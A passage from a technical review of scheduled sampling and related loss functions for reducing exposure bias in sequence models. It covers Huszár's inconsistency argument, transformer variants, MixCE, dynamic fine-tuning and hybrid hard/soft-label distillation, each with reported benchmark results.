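This is the SFT loss with a different prefix. The targets still come from the reference, and no gradient flows back through the choice of the inserted token. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives teacher forcing, and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ builds every prefix from the model's own tokens.

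Suppose the library summariser predicts "approves" and this token replaces "rejects". The model then has to predict "plan" after "Council approves" and, some tokens later, "stays open" with the same wrong verb still in the summary. This trains it to follow the article even after an early error.

The schedule lowers $\varepsilon$ during training, so that a model with random weights does not begin by learning from its own gibberish. Bengio and colleagues suggest three forms, where $i$ counts the updates and $k$ and $c$ set the speed:

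$$\text{linear: } \varepsilon_i = \max(\varepsilon_{\min},\, k - ci) \qquad \text{exponential: } \varepsilon_i = k^i \qquad \text{inverse sigmoid: } \varepsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}$$

The inverse sigmoid stays near 1 for a long time and then falls steeply. *Scheduled Sampling Based on Decoding Steps for Neural Machine Translation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2021) uses $k = 20{,}000$. With that value, $\varepsilon$ is still above 0.99 after 100,000 updates, reaches 0.5 at about 198,000, and is below 0.01 at 300,000.

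Bengio and colleagues tested the method on recurrent networks. Their main task was image captioning, which they scored by overlap with human captions.

| Tokens in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only (teacher forcing) | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Reference mixed with the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Reference mixed with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

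Choosing between reference tokens and the model's own once per caption, instead of once per token, was as bad as using only the model's own tokens, probably because consecutive errors amplified each other early in training. Scheduled sampling also raised a sentence parser's F1 score from 86.5 to 88.1, and it helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning competition in 2015.

Replacing reference tokens with random words produces more than half of the improvement in CIDEr, although random words are nothing like the mistakes the model makes. Some of the benefit therefore comes simply from corrupting the prefix, which discourages the model from relying on it too heavily. Bengio and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the method helped the parser, which had only 40,000 training sentences, by reducing the mismatch between training and use or by reducing overfitting.

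### When the reference token is the wrong target

*Professor Forcing* (2016) describes scheduled sampling as closely related to DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm that collects an expert's actions in the states the learner visits. But scheduled sampling uses the reference token at each position as the target instead of consulting an expert, and that token may not be a sensible continuation of the mixed prefix.

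If the summariser begins "Council has", as in "Council has rejected", the next target is still "plan", the third word of the reference, so training raises the probability of "Council has plan". Having a teacher relabel the model's own prefixes would avoid this, but would require running the teacher.

*Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the model's output and the reference have the same length. The reference is "We should comply with the rule", and the model writes "abide" instead of "comply". The next target is "with", so the model learns to write "abide with".

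### Two passes for transformers

Scheduled sampling adds almost nothing to a recurrent network's training time, because the network already processes a sequence one position at a time. But it prevents a transformer from processing all positions in a single parallel pass, because the model's token at position 5 depends on which tokens the training code replaced at positions 1 to 4. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* therefore calls the original algorithm inherently sequential.

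Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, run the decoder twice with the same weights. The first pass uses the reference prefix and predicts every position at once. They then replace some reference tokens with these predictions, and a second pass computes the loss on the mixed sequence. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), which combines the procedure with a different loss, notes that two passes are still faster than generating token by token.

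In the two-pass version, the model predicts every inserted token from a gold prefix, even if the token before it has also been replaced. The mixed prefix therefore contains several separate mistakes rather than one mistake and the errors that follow from it. If errors accumulate mainly because each one makes the next more likely, the two-pass version leaves out much of the problem.

Mihaylova and Martins's results were mixed. For German–English translation, teacher forcing scored 29.6 BLEU, but inserting the model's most probable word lowered this to 20.6. Inserting a weighted average of several candidate words' vectors did better, scoring 29.3 to 29.6. For Japanese–English, these averages scored 19.7 to 20.9, compared with 19.5 for teacher forcing. When gradients also flowed through the first pass, every result was worse than teacher forcing, with scores of 10.6 to 27.6 on German–English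 and 16.0 to 18.8 on Japanese–English.

Others have inserted the most probable word without such a collapse, so the schedule may have been the cause. Mihaylova and Martins report that quality degraded when $\varepsilon$ fell too fast, and suggest more teacher forcing at the start. Several later experiments start from a model already trained with teacher forcing, as SFT on a pre-trained model would.

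### Choosing which tokens to insert and where

Zhang and colleagues tried to insert better words, which they call oracle words. The word-level version adds random Gumbel noise to the model's scores and takes the highest-scoring word, which is equivalent to sampling from the model's distribution. The sentence-level version generates several complete translations with beam search and takes the words from the one with the highest BLEU score against the reference. The search must produce exactly as many words as the reference so that the positions correspond.

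They tested each component on Chinese–English translation with a recurrent network:

| Words inserted into the prefix | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (teacher forcing) | 37.73 |
| Most probable word | 38.94 |
| Most probable word after adding noise | 39.50 |
| Best translation from beam search | 39.56 |
| Best translation from beam search with noise | 40.09 |

With a transformer, the word-level version raised the score from 47.21 to 47.75, and the sentence-level version raised it to 48.72. For English–German, a transformer scored 27.34 with teacher forcing, 28.05 with ordinary scheduled sampling and 28.65 with the full method.

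A translation chosen for its similarity to the reference is more likely to fit the reference targets, which may explain why it helps. It can still conflict with them. If the chosen translation is "We should abide by the rule", the target after "abide" is "with", the next word in the reference.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that most of the improvement comes from reducing exposure bias, because in a sample of training sentences their model gave a higher probability than the baseline did to 65% of the reference words. This does not follow, because a model that had improved for any other reason could also give most reference words a higher probability.

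Ordinary scheduled sampling replaces early and late tokens at the same rate, but in real use errors become more frequent as a translation gets longer. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the reference token at position $t$ with probability $0.99^t$, which replaces about 10% of tokens at position 10 and 39% at position 50. On English–German, a standard-size transformer scored 27.90 with teacher forcing, 28.40 with ordinary scheduled sampling, 28.83 with the new rule, and 28.98 when the new rule was combined with a schedule over training. Replacing more tokens at the start of the sentence than at the end was worse than replacing half the tokens at every position.

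Their comparison also includes a method that adds random noise to the decoder's inputs and never uses the model's predictions. It scored 28.45, slightly more than ordinary scheduled sampling. Across six comparisons, covering three language pairs and two model sizes, ordinary scheduled sampling beat the noise method only once, by 0.04 points. As with the random words in captioning, much of the gain seems not to depend on showing the model its own mistakes. The position-based rule beat the noise method in all six comparisons, but Liu and colleagues did not try noise that increases with position, so the advantage could come entirely from where the rule changes the inputs.

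### Why the objective is inconsistent

A training objective is consistent if a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited data would recover the true distribution. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling, unlike maximum likelihood, is inconsistent.

Suppose the training data consist of the strings AB and BA in equal numbers, and the model receives no input. With teacher forcing, the model learns to begin with each letter half the time and always to write the other letter next.

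With 200 training strings and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 100 strings keep their first letter. In 50 of these the prefix is A and the target is B, and in the other 50 the prefix is B and the target is A. In the remaining 100 strings, the model's own first letter replaces the original, and it is equally likely to be A or B whatever the string. Each of the four combinations of prefix and target therefore occurs 25 times in these 100 strings, including A followed by A.

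Altogether, the prefix A occurs 100 times, 75 times with the target B and 25 times with the target A. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces these proportions, so it writes B after A with probability 0.75. By symmetry, it writes A after B with the same probability. A quarter of its outputs are therefore AA or BB, which never occur in the data.

In general, let $p$ be the data distribution and $q$ the model. If the first token is $z$, the best prediction for a second token $b$ is

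$$q(b \mid z) = \frac{\varepsilon\, p(z)\, p(b \mid z) + (1-\varepsilon)\, q(z)\, p(b)}{\varepsilon\, p(z) + (1-\varepsilon)\, q(z)}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from gold prefixes. In the second term, $p(b)$ is the overall frequency of $b$ at that position, because the inserted token carries no information about which reference the target came from. In the example, the formula gives

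$$q(\text{B} \mid \text{A}) = \frac{1 + \varepsilon}{2}$$

This is 1 under teacher forcing and falls to 0.5 as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, where half of all outputs are impossible strings. The model then chooses the second letter independently of the first, matching only how often each letter occurs in second place. Huszár describes the extreme case as a network that uses its hidden state only to count positions. Such a model recovers from mistakes only because its predictions don't depend on the tokens it has already produced.

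Huszár's derivation assumes that the inserted token is sampled from the model, but he expects the conclusion to hold for the most probable token too. A small change to the example supports this. If 60% of the strings are AB and 40% are BA, the most probable first letter is always A. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the model again learns to write B after A with probability 0.75, although it still always writes A after B. As a result, 15% of its sampled outputs are AA.

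The result describes where training would end if it ran to convergence at a fixed $\varepsilon$. In practice, training starts near the teacher-forcing solution, lowers $\varepsilon$ gradually and stops early, usually when a validation score peaks. Huszár suggests this may explain how an inconsistent method could still win a captioning competition.

### How a source text weakens the objection

Translation and summarisation have an input, which can change the answer completely. Suppose the input is a digit, where 1 means the target is AB and 2 means it is BA. When the input is 1, the second target token is B whether the prefix contains A or B, so a model trained with scheduled sampling can learn to write AB every time it sees a 1, at any value of $\varepsilon$.

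This works because the input determines the second letter, so the model can predict it even though the inserted letter still carries no information about the reference. If the model did write a wrong first letter, it would still write the correct second one, which is the recovery that scheduled sampling is meant to teach.

Few real inputs determine the output so fully. Suppose half the translators of a sentence write "comply with" and half write "abide by", as in the AB and BA example. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ideal solution produces one of the mismatched pairs, "comply by" or "abide with", a quarter of the time. The objection therefore matters more in tasks such as summarisation, where the source allows many wordings, than in tasks such as parsing, where it allows few.

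The one test on a pre-trained summariser only loosely fits this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned ProphetNet, a pre-trained encoder-decoder model, on two collections of news summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, whose summaries are several sentences long, ordinary scheduled sampling lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, from 44.08 to 43.47. On Gigaword, whose summaries are headline-length, it raised the score from 39.59 to 39.77.

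Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to using too few model tokens late in the summary. That cannot be the whole explanation, because teacher forcing uses none and scored higher. Inconsistency could explain the drop, but the schedule they list would have replaced only about 5% of tokens even at the end of training, so a large effect would be surprising. They don't report how much these scores vary between runs. Their combined schedule reached 44.40, so choosing positions carefully at least avoided the drop.

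### Forgetting how to continue a correct prefix

Korakakis and Vlachos (2022), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether models trained this way ignore the prefix. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which traces a transformer's prediction back through the network and divides the credit for it among the input tokens. The shares of the source sentence and the prefix add up to 1. In models trained by teacher forcing, the source's share fell as the prefix got longer, particularly when the models were given a fluent prefix unrelated to the source. The source's share fell less in models trained with scheduled sampling.

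This confirms the direction of Huszár's prediction, though these models still used the prefix. Korakakis and Vlachos consider the change an advantage in translation because the prefix may contain mistakes, while the source stays the same. Wang and Sennrich's hallucinating translation models also seemed to need this change, since the source had little influence on them once a hallucination had begun.

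However, scheduled sampling had a drawback. Korakakis and Vlachos had the models predict each word of a translation from the gold prefix and scored the resulting sequence. The table shows the BLEU scores for transformers.

| Training | German–English, model prefixes | German–English, gold prefixes | Vietnamese–English, model prefixes | Vietnamese–English, gold prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 34.08 | 35.96 | 27.13 | 29.14 |
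| Scheduled sampling | 34.65 | 29.84 | 27.57 | 22.42 |
| Scheduled sampling with elastic weight consolidation | 35.19 | 33.17 | 28.16 | 26.05 |

Gold prefixes helped the models trained by teacher forcing but harmed those trained with scheduled sampling. The scheduled-sampling models had first been trained by teacher forcing, so Korakakis and Vlachos interpret this as catastrophic forgetting, in which learning to continue mixed prefixes made the models worse at continuing correct ones.

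Their remedy is elastic weight consolidation, an existing method against forgetting. It adds a penalty to the scheduled-sampling loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{0})^2$$

Here $\theta_j^{0}$ is the value of weight $j$ after teacher forcing, and $F_j$ estimates how much that weight matters for predictions after gold prefixes. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps important weights close to their old values and lets the rest change freely.

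The penalty recovered more than half of the loss on gold prefixes and also improved ordinary translation by about half a BLEU point over plain scheduled sampling on four language pairs. In a small human evaluation of 100 German–English translations, adequacy ratings on a 1-to-5 scale averaged 4.23 with teacher forcing, 4.35 with scheduled sampling and 4.41 with the penalty. Korakakis and Vlachos acknowledge that a well-tuned schedule could in principle strike the same balance, but they found $\lambda$ much easier to tune. Estimating $F_j$ takes extra computation.

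How much the model forgets depends heavily on the test. In *Recovery Should Never Deviate from Ground Truth*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave their models gold prefixes of every length and let them finish each translation themselves. (This is not the group that measured exposure bias on Wikipedia text.) Scheduled sampling scored 41.20 on German–English, against 41.37 for teacher forcing, and did slightly better on two other language pairs.

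In this test the model only has to be consistent with the gold prefix and its own continuation. In the test by Korakakis and Vlachos, consecutive words come from separate predictions, so the result can mix parts of two good translations, such as "abide" from one and "with" from the other. A model that gives its prefix less weight may make this error more often. The large drop therefore shows that scheduled sampling changed how the models use correct prefixes, but it probably exaggerates the harm in normal use, where the same models translated slightly better than before.

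### A schedule based on accuracy and an imitation loss

The right schedule depends on the dataset, the batch size and how quickly the model learns. Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty (2023), in *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, let the model's accuracy set it instead. A first pass with the gold prefix shows what share of the reference tokens the model predicts correctly. The number of tokens to replace is then

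$$N \sim \beta \cdot \text{Uniform}(0,\; \text{accuracy} \times T)$$

If the model predicts 12 of 20 tokens correctly and $\beta = 0.5$, the training code replaces between 0 and 6 of them, chosen at random. A sentence with fewer correct predictions keeps more of its reference tokens at any stage of training.

The method also adds an imitation loss, which penalises the model for predicting differently after the mixed prefix than after the gold one:

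$$\alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^{*}_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t})\big)$$

Training treats the first distribution as fixed. On English–German translation, a large transformer scored 29.2 with teacher forcing, 29.5 with ordinary scheduled sampling, 29.6 with the new schedule and 30.1 with the imitation loss added. The imitation loss provides most of the gain, and the new schedule mostly reduces the tuning needed.

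Even with the imitation loss, the objective is inconsistent, because the target is the model's prediction after the gold prefix rather than the right continuation of the mixed prefix. For example, if A replaces the first letter of BA, the target is what the model predicts after B, which is A, so training still raises the probability of AA.

Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text, where the model has no separate source to rely on. Test perplexity was 13.4 with teacher forcing, 14.3 with scheduled sampling and 13.9 with their method. Both alternatives made the model worse at predicting real text from real prefixes, as we might expect from Huszár's argument. The generated text did not clearly improve. On MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 100, the three models scored 71.9, 72.5 and 73.1, with standard deviations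 of 3 to 9 points.

The clearest difference appeared with deliberately bad prompts. When Lin and colleagues repeated the last word of a prompt up to ten times, their model repeated itself much less than the models trained with teacher forcing or ordinary scheduled sampling. On prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, its average toxicity score was 0.29, compared with 0.36 for both of the others.

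A model that gave its prefix less weight would do well on both tests. Giving the prefix less weight could be a drawback in a chat assistant, which should follow the instructions in its prompt. But scheduled sampling during SFT would replace only answer tokens, so the model could learn to give less weight to its own output while still relying on the prompt. Lin and colleagues did not test this case.

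### Keeping the reference more probable than the mistake

He and colleagues identified another possible side effect. Training a model to continue well after an error can make the whole erroneous sequence more probable than the reference. Suppose the summariser gives "rejects" a probability of 0.45 after "Council" and "approves" 0.40. If it then gives "plan" 0.5 after "rejects" but 0.6 after "approves", the two beginnings have these probabilities:

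$$\text{"rejects plan"}: 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.225 \qquad \text{"approves plan"}: 0.40 \times 0.6 = 0.24$$

Beam search would now rank the false beginning first.

To prevent this, they add two terms to maximum likelihood. One requires the reference token to be more probable than its competitors after an error, which is the usual aim of scheduled sampling. The other limits the probability of the reference token $y^{*}_t$ after a prefix that ends in a wrong token, $\hat{y}_{t-1}$:

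$$\max\big\{0,\; \rho + \log p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t-1}, \hat{y}_{t-1}) - \log p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})\big\}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, this term is zero once the probability after the error is at most 99% of the probability after the gold prefix. In the example, "plan" would then have a probability of at most 0.495 after "approves", and the true beginning would rank above the false one. The term does not guarantee this order in general, because the false beginning could still rank higher if the model gave "approves" a much higher probability than "rejects".

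The full method scored 28.10 BLEU on German–English, compared with 27.78 for scheduled sampling and 27.57 for teacher forcing. On English–Russian it scored 17.35, compared with 16.78 and 15.87. Each pass through the data took about half an hour, while two methods that score whole sampled translations needed 10 and 14 hours on the same hardware.

There is less evidence that the side effect was a serious problem. He et al. measured how often a pair of tokens beginning with the model's most likely mistake was more probable than the reference pair. On German–English, this happened in 12.5% of cases with teacher forcing, 12.7% with scheduled sampling and 12.3% with their method. On English–Russian, it was slightly less common with scheduled sampling than with teacher forcing. Such small differences are unlikely to explain the gains by themselves.

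In their training curves, the loss that measures recovery after a wrong token fell even when they trained without the recovery term. Teacher forcing alone therefore teaches some recovery, which is consistent with the self-recovery that other researchers observed in models writing Wikipedia text.

### Replacing a label instead of tokens

*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, December 2025) applies scheduled sampling to one decision instead of a whole sequence. It fine-tunes T5, a pre-trained encoder-decoder model, on notes from a Canadian telephone health service. The model first predicts how urgently a patient needs care, choosing from 12 labels, and then writes an explanation based on that label. Ordinary training would always supply the correct label for the explanation, but in use the model has to explain its own choice, which may be wrong.

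They therefore replaced the reference label with the model's prediction, with a probability that rose from 0 to 0.9 during training. Because the model generates the label before the explanation, any error in the inserted label is one the model would really make, which isn't true of many tokens inserted by the two-pass method. With the 250-million-parameter T5, this raised the F1 score for the labels from 57.3 to 59.9, while BLEU for the explanations hardly changed, from 22.6 to 22.7. On a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions, the label score stayed at 68 and BLEU for the explanations rose from 3.1 to 3.6, but the test set had only 82 questions.

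On the health-service notes, the labels improved more than the explanations, which is odd because the mismatch affects only the explanations. The method also keeps the original weakness of scheduled sampling. When the predicted label is wrong, the target is still the reference explanation, which argues for the correct label. If the model predicts that a patient can wait until tomorrow, training may reward it for explaining why the patient should go to hospital now. However, when a language model rated how well the explanations supported the labels, this method scored 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for another way of fine-tuning T5. Hasan and colleagues did not report that rating for their method without scheduled sampling, so the difference may come from other parts of the training.

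## Losses that mix maximum likelihood with a second objective

Mixed losses add a second term to the maximum-likelihood loss or give some tokens more weight than others, whereas scheduled sampling keeps the loss and changes the prefixes. Many mixed losses still use only gold prefixes, so the library summariser never has to continue from "Council approves" during training. Such a loss may make that mistake rarer, but it can't train the model to continue after making it.

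In the earlier recovery model, a 1% error rate without recovery leads to 37.2 steps off track in 100. Halving the error rate reduces this to 21.5, while keeping it at 1% and adding a 5% chance of recovery per step reduces it to 14.1. A loss on gold prefixes directly trains a model only to make fewer errors. Losses that score whole sampled outputs can also train it to recover, but they are slower and less stable.

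### The model's own top token as a second target

A sentence usually has many good translations, and the reference contains only one. When a trained model prefers a different word from the reference, that word may well be a synonym. *Mixed Cross Entropy Loss for Neural Machine Translation* therefore makes the model's most probable token, $\hat{y}_t$, a second target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[(1-\alpha) \log p_\theta(y^{*}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t}) + \alpha \log p_\theta(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y^{*}_{<t})\Big]$$

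The weight $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 during training, because early predictions are unreliable.

If the summariser's top word after "Council" is "blocks", this works as intended. But suppose the model gives "approves" a probability of 0.5 and "rejects" 0.3, as in the earlier example. The errors that drive the SFT update are then +0.7 for "rejects" and −0.5 for "approves". With $\alpha = 0.5$, they become +0.2 and 0, so the loss no longer penalises the false word, "approves".

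In translation, synonyms seem to be common enough for the method to help. BLEU rose from 31.4 to 32.0 on Romanian–English, from 30.2 to 30.7 on Russian–English and from 26.9 to 27.3 on English–German. On 500 sentences with ten extra reference translations each, the average gain was about 0.6, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to imitate one translator. The model also became more confident, with the BLEU overlap between different samples for the same sentence rising from 17.5 to 26.0, as one would expect from a loss that rewards output to which the model already assigns high probability.

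This version uses only gold prefixes. A second version adds scheduled sampling, so the model predicts both targets from a mixed prefix. The second target is still the model's own prediction from the gold prefix, which should make its predictions similar for both prefixes. Compared with ordinary scheduled sampling, the extra target added 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 BLEU on the three language pairs. With gold prefixes it had added 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so most of the benefit does not seem to depend on exposing the model to its mistakes.

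A control experiment supports the same conclusion. On Romanian–English validation data, adding the second target raised the score of scheduled sampling from 32.66 to 33.64. The control replaced that target with a random word from the vocabulary whenever the model's top token was wrong, and it still scored 33.26. About 60% of the gain therefore came from something like ordinary regularisation.

### How MixCE becomes a token weight

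Maximum likelihood penalises a model only lightly for giving a little probability to nonsense. To discourage this more strongly, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, combine ordinary cross-entropy with its reverse. (This is not the group that proposed oracle words for scheduled sampling.) Their objective is

$$-\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}[\log p_\theta(y)] \;-\; (1-\eta)\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\log p_{\text{data}}(y)]$$

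The second term is lower when outputs sampled from the model are more probable as human text. Unlike reverse KL divergence, it has no term that rewards variety, so on its own it is lowest when the model always writes the single most probable human text.

As written, this objective would expose the model to its own prefixes. But nobody knows the true probability of human text, so Zhang and colleagues replace the second term with something they can compute. One of their two derivations has three steps:

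1. Split the term into positions. At each position, the model continues a prefix that it wrote itself, and the score is the log probability that a person would have chosen the same token.
2. Replace the log probability with the probability.
3. Replace the model prefixes with gold ones.

At each position, the quantity to maximise is now $\sum_v p_\theta(v)\,p_{\text{data}}(v)$, which is the average probability that the model gives to a person's next token. The reference provides one such token. Training therefore raises $p_t$, the model's probability for the reference token, instead of its logarithm. Since $\nabla p_t = p_t \nabla \log p_t$, the result is the usual SFT gradient multiplied by $p_t$, and the whole mixture gives each token a weight:

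$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\eta + (1-\eta)\,p_t\big]\, \nabla \log p_t$$

With $\eta = 0.5$, a token with probability 0.9 has a weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, and a token with probability 0.05 has a weight of 0.525. The update also depends on $\nabla \log p_t$, which raises the reference token's score in proportion to $1 - p_t$. The table includes both factors.

| Loss | Weight, p = 0.9 | Weight, p = 0.05 | Push on the score, p = 0.9 | Push on the score, p = 0.05 |
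|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (η = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.950 |
| MixCE (η = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.095 | 0.499 |
| Probability weight only (η = 0) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.048 |

SFT applies the largest gradient to the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. MixCE halves that gradient, and at η = 0 an unlikely token receives a smaller gradient than one the model has almost learned.

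This sharpens the model's distribution. Suppose 60% of references continue "Council" with "rejects" and 40% with "blocks". The SFT loss alone is lowest when the model gives "rejects" a probability of 60%. The probability that minimizes the mixed loss is about 65% with η = 0.5, 84% with η = 0.1, and 100% with η = 0.

Zhang and colleagues defend moderate sharpening by observing that GPT-2 gives a higher average probability to human text than to its own samples. Promoting likely tokens therefore moves the model's output towards human text, at least until it reaches the very probable and repetitive text that greedy decoding produces. Their models degenerated when trained with η = 0 alone.

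Step 3 removes the one feature of the objective that could have taught the model to recover from its errors. Their tests on artificial languages indicate how much of the original objective's benefit is lost through the approximations. In these languages each word depends only on the one before it and the true probabilities are known, so the researchers could also train with the original objective. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words with word-pair frequencies from web text, the average distance from the true distribution was 0.0810 with maximum likelihood, 0.0744 with the original objective and 0.0794 with the practical version. The practical version achieved about a quarter of the original objective's improvement over maximum likelihood. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of gold prefixes from that of dropping the logarithm.

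The measured gains were much larger on real text, but they disappeared when the texts compared had the same length. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles and sampled from it without restriction. MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.75 with maximum likelihood to 0.95 with MixCE, although perplexity worsened from 18.2 to 23.4. But MAUVE is very sensitive to whether texts differ in length or break off early. When the researchers compared random 100-token fragments, both models scored 0.93.

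Human judgements are better evidence. Raters preferred the MixCE model's text in 135 comparisons and the other model's in 85, with 95 ties. The result was similar for web text (139 to 79), but raters had no clear preference between the two models on stories (111 to 119).

Restricting sampling to likely tokens helped the maximum-likelihood models catch up. With a carefully tuned cut-off, their MAUVE score on Wikipedia rose to 0.96, compared with 0.97 for MixCE. A developer could therefore get much of what MixCE builds into the weights by adjusting the decoding settings instead. MixCE did not eliminate the loops that appear with greedy decoding.

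### Dynamic fine-tuning is the case η = 0

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed dynamic fine-tuning, which multiplies each token's loss by its probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\, \log p_t$$

Here, sg means that we treat the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient is again $p_t \nabla \log p_t$, so this is the MixCE update with η = 0. Zhang and colleagues point out that GOLD, an earlier method from 2021, gives the same update if every token receives the same reward.

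Wu and colleagues cite both methods but derive theirs differently. They rewrite SFT as a form of reinforcement learning in which only an exact copy of the reference earns a reward, and the reward is divided by the model's probability of producing that copy. They argue that this gives unlikely references too much weight, and they multiply by the probability to cancel the division.

That argument concerns the probability of the whole sequence. A 100-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a probability of about 0.00003, so the correction nearly eliminates the update. When Wu and colleagues tried this sequence-level correction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 15.8, compared with 15.9 before training. With the token-level weight, which they introduced mainly for numerical stability, the average was 31.6, so the derivation doesn't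 really explain why the method works.

The results themselves are striking. The models trained on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the scores are averages over the same benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

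Zhang and colleagues found that η = 0 ruined open-ended text, but a mathematics problem needs only one good solution, so losing the alternatives does little harm. Sharpening also helps when sampling at a temperature of 1.0, as Wu and colleagues did, because a single unlikely token can spoil a calculation. A lower temperature might have given the SFT models some of this benefit.

Another experiment nearly separates the effect of the weight from that of the prefixes. Wu and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write four solutions to each problem and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. Ordinary SFT scored 18.0 after training on the reference solutions and 24.0 after training on the model's own. Dynamic fine-tuning scored 31.6 and 35.4, respectively. Changing the weight therefore raised scores by 11 to 14 points, and using the model's own solutions raised them by 4 to 6. Dynamic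 fine-tuning clearly improves these models, but probably not by reducing exposure bias.

Weighting the loss by the target token's probability could do more to preserve the pre-trained representations. When "rejects" has a probability of 0.3, the weight shrinks the errors of 0.7 and −0.5 to 0.21 and −0.15, which should change the hidden vectors less. However, a higher mathematics score does not show that unrelated features were preserved, and a lower learning rate would also make the updates smaller.

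The weight clearly hurts performance when the model has to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, whereas dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. A fact that the model hasn't learned has a low probability, so its weight is close to zero.

Yu and colleagues' survey describes many other ways to weight tokens and notes that probability alone cannot distinguish a difficult reasoning step from a noisy token. Some newer methods therefore also use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. One gives extra weight to reference tokens that have low probability when entropy is also low. Other methods train only on the tokens with the highest loss, which is nearly the opposite of dynamic fine-tuning. The best choice probably depends on whether the model needs to use existing knowledge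 more reliably or acquire new knowledge.

### Bridges, gardens and hard labels

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, do claim to reduce exposure bias without showing the model its own errors, and they measure the reduction. They train a small student model on text from a larger teacher. With a hard label, the student learns to predict the one token that the teacher wrote, as in SFT. With a soft label, it learns to match the teacher's whole distribution for the next token. Their hybrid loss mixes the two:

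$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}}$$

Distilling a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into a 3-billion-parameter one gave an average score on four reasoning benchmarks of 53.6 with a fixed mixture of hard and soft labels, compared with 52.5 with hard labels alone and 51.9 with soft labels alone. The mixture's advantage is unexpected if the soft loss is forward KL divergence, because a hard label is then a noisy sample of the same target, and both losses have the same minimum with unlimited data.

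The mixture performed better even though it matched the teacher less closely on the training text than soft labels alone did. Wang and colleagues so measured exposure bias, defined as the student's error on its own prefixes minus its error on teacher prefixes. Adding hard labels increased the error on teacher prefixes but reduced exposure bias by more.

They attribute this to differences in how much a wrong token matters at each position. At a "bridge", the next token must be exact, as with the plus or minus sign in a calculation, while in a "garden" several tokens would work. In the library summary, the position after "Council" is a bridge if "approves" is a serious possibility, and the position where either "stays open" or "remains open" could begin is a garden.

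To make this precise, they imagine forcing the teacher to write token $a$ after prefix $s$ and then letting it continue normally. The sensitivity $\kappa(a \mid s)$ is the resulting increase in the student's total error, per visit to $s$. Under some technical conditions, they prove that

$$\text{exposure bias} \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{teacher}}\Big[\sum_a \kappa(a \mid s)\,\big|p_\theta(a \mid s) - p_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)\big| + C\,\|p_\theta(\cdot \mid s) - p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s)\|_1^2\Big]$$

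where $C$ is a constant. Suppose $\kappa$ is 5 nats for "approves" and the student gives that word 0.05 more probability than the teacher does. This adds 0.25 nats to the first term. An excess of 0.30 on a harmless synonym with $\kappa = 0.1$ adds only 0.03. Soft labels, they argue, leave some probability on dangerous tokens at bridges, while hard labels concentrate it on the teacher's choice but suppress harmless variety in gardens.

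This argument is partly convincing. A loss on fixed prefixes can reduce exposure bias by making the student less likely to leave familiar text. But it doesn't train the student to recover after leaving it, and $\kappa$ depends on how badly the student does after the wrong token. The account of hard labels is less complete, because they favour the safe token only when the teacher already strongly favours it. If the teacher gives "approves" a probability of 10%, a sampled label will be "approves" one time in ten, and nothing in the loss marks it as dangerous.

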